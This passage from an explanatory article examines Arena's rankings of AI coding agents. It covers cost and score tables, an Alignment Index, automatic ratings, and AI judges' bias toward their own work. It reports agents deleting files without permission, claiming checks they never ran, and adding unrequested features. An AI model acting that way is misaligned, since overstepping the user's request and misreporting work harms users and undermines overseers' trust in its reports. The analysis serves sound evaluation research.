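| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 1,315 | $4.71 | 9.1 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 1,380 | $8.60 | 26.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 1,244 | $1.55 | 4.8 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 1,329 | $8.38 | not given |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 1,232 | $0.80 | 6.5 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 1,241 | $2.13 | 20.8 minutes |

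(The index now uses a scale in the thousands instead of percentages. The chess-style formula for pairwise votes doesn't apply to it, so a 65-point lead can't be turned into a win rate.)

All three models scored better and cost more at the higher setting. Sonnet gained 85 points at more than five times the cost, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained only nine at almost three times the cost. More effort doesn't necessarily mean more features, since it may go into planning or testing, and nobody has counted the features in these sessions. But a developer who wants a high rank has little reason to choose the cheaper setting, even when the extra work adds very few points.

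Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 1,487 points, 107 more than the runner-up. Its median task took an hour and cost $33.11. On task completion alone, it came second with 1,338 points, behind Sonnet 5.5 with 1,346, so its overall lead must come from praise, steerability or bash reliability. Elaborate work could have helped it earn praise, but a lead on bash reliability would mostly reflect competence with commands.

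Arena has so far randomised only the main model, but it plans to use the same method to randomise the tools, the system prompt and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). That would help show whether agents overbuild because of the model or because of the product's instructions. For example, Arena could instruct the agent to keep changes small in a random half of sessions and see whether users were happier.

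In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and a third agent called Pi. It found that the choice of harness could significantly change the cost of running an agent, even when success rates were similar. Some of the extra spending evidently didn't improve success rates, but it may have gone on rereading files rather than writing needless code.

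### Does the Alignment Index count extra features?

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that looks more directly at whether agents stay within their instructions. The Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena defines the three failures it measures as follows:

- **Unauthorised action:** "Acting beyond the user’s request or permissions."
- **False attribution:** attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
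- **Deceptive completion:** claiming that a task is complete when it isn't.

To detect an unauthorised action, a person or program has to compare the record of what the agent did with what the user asked for or allowed. This is easy when the user sets a clear limit, but much harder when the request leaves most decisions to the agent.

Arena reported that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and that newer generations of models did better than older ones. Even the leading models failed in serious ways, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks they never ran. Several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

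The order of neighbouring models may not mean much. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model that took unauthorised actions in, for example, 2% of its sessions would have about 67 recorded cases, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.5%.

Read literally, Arena's definition covers overbuilding, since a feature that nobody asked for is beyond the request. In practice it depends on how far the labelling goes. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the date format on a website:

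- The agent also deletes an old settings file. This is clearly unauthorised, and Arena gives deleted files as an example.
- The agent also rewrites the calendar page. By the wording of the definition this should count, but a lenient reviewer could treat it as part of the repair.
- The user had asked for a whole new website, and the agent adds a dark mode. Few people would call this unauthorised, because the request left the design to the agent.

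The index probably counts few cases like the last two. Arena's examples are destructive acts and false claims, not surplus features. If every needless addition counted as an unauthorised action, such actions would be routine. In Goel and colleagues' study, even an agent as restrained as Sonnet 5 left about one unneeded block of code for every three tasks.

A high rank on the Alignment Index is weak evidence of restraint, because two of the three failures it counts concern honesty, and a model can report its work truthfully while doing far too much. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 both did well on alignment, but Grok scored far lower than Opus on FrontierCode 2.0. Excess code may not be the reason, but maintainers clearly look for things the index doesn't measure. A model's rate of unauthorised actions would be more informative than its overall rank, especially for small changes to existing projects.

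Arena's agent safety board, published on 3 December 2026, measures how often 15 open-weight models carry out dangerous requests, such as fraud or hacking. A model therefore can't lose points on it for building too much.

### Can automatic ratings inherit voters' tastes?

AutoEval gives a new model a provisional rating on real tasks until enough people have voted. Arena calls these ratings "calibrated", which presumably means it adjusts them to agree with the votes other models have received.

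If so, the better AutoEval works, the more closely it matches voters' tastes. Suppose people choose the more elaborate of two working apps 65% of the time. An automatic rating that predicts their votes perfectly will favour the more elaborate app just as often, whether or not its extras are useful.

An imperfect rating adds errors of its own. Stronger models tend to build more and also make fewer mistakes, so software calibrated on their past results could end up scoring apps as more reliable because they are rich. It would then underrate a new model whose plain apps always work. People's votes would correct that error within weeks, but the score would still reflect voters' own preference for rich apps. The provisional rating would still matter, because a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

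In Arena's study, AI judges also favored their own work, choosing it 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model as judge would choose it in 68%. By the formula for pairwise votes, that is a shift of about 200 Arena points.

An LLM judge may sometimes be right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that larger, more capable models often show a stronger preference for their own answers, and ask whether this is a harmful bias or simply reflects the better answers those models give. This was hard to tell from earlier studies because they relied mainly on subjective tasks.

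Arena's comparison with people helps, since voters would also tend to choose a visibly better answer. It is less decisive for code, because a judge that reads the source files might prefer its own app for handling errors that voters never triggered. The judge might also just recognise a familiar way of laying out a page. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether the apps that judges prefer really work better.

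If a developer uses an AI judge's scores as a training reward, the judge's preference for its own work won't necessarily make apps more elaborate. A judge that writes sparse code may favour sparse code from other models too. But a judge that learned from people's votes to build elaborate apps could pass that preference on to a model whose developer never used votes. Combining judges from several companies would dilute each judge's preference for its own work, but it would do little about a preference for elaborate apps if all the judges had learned it from similar voters.
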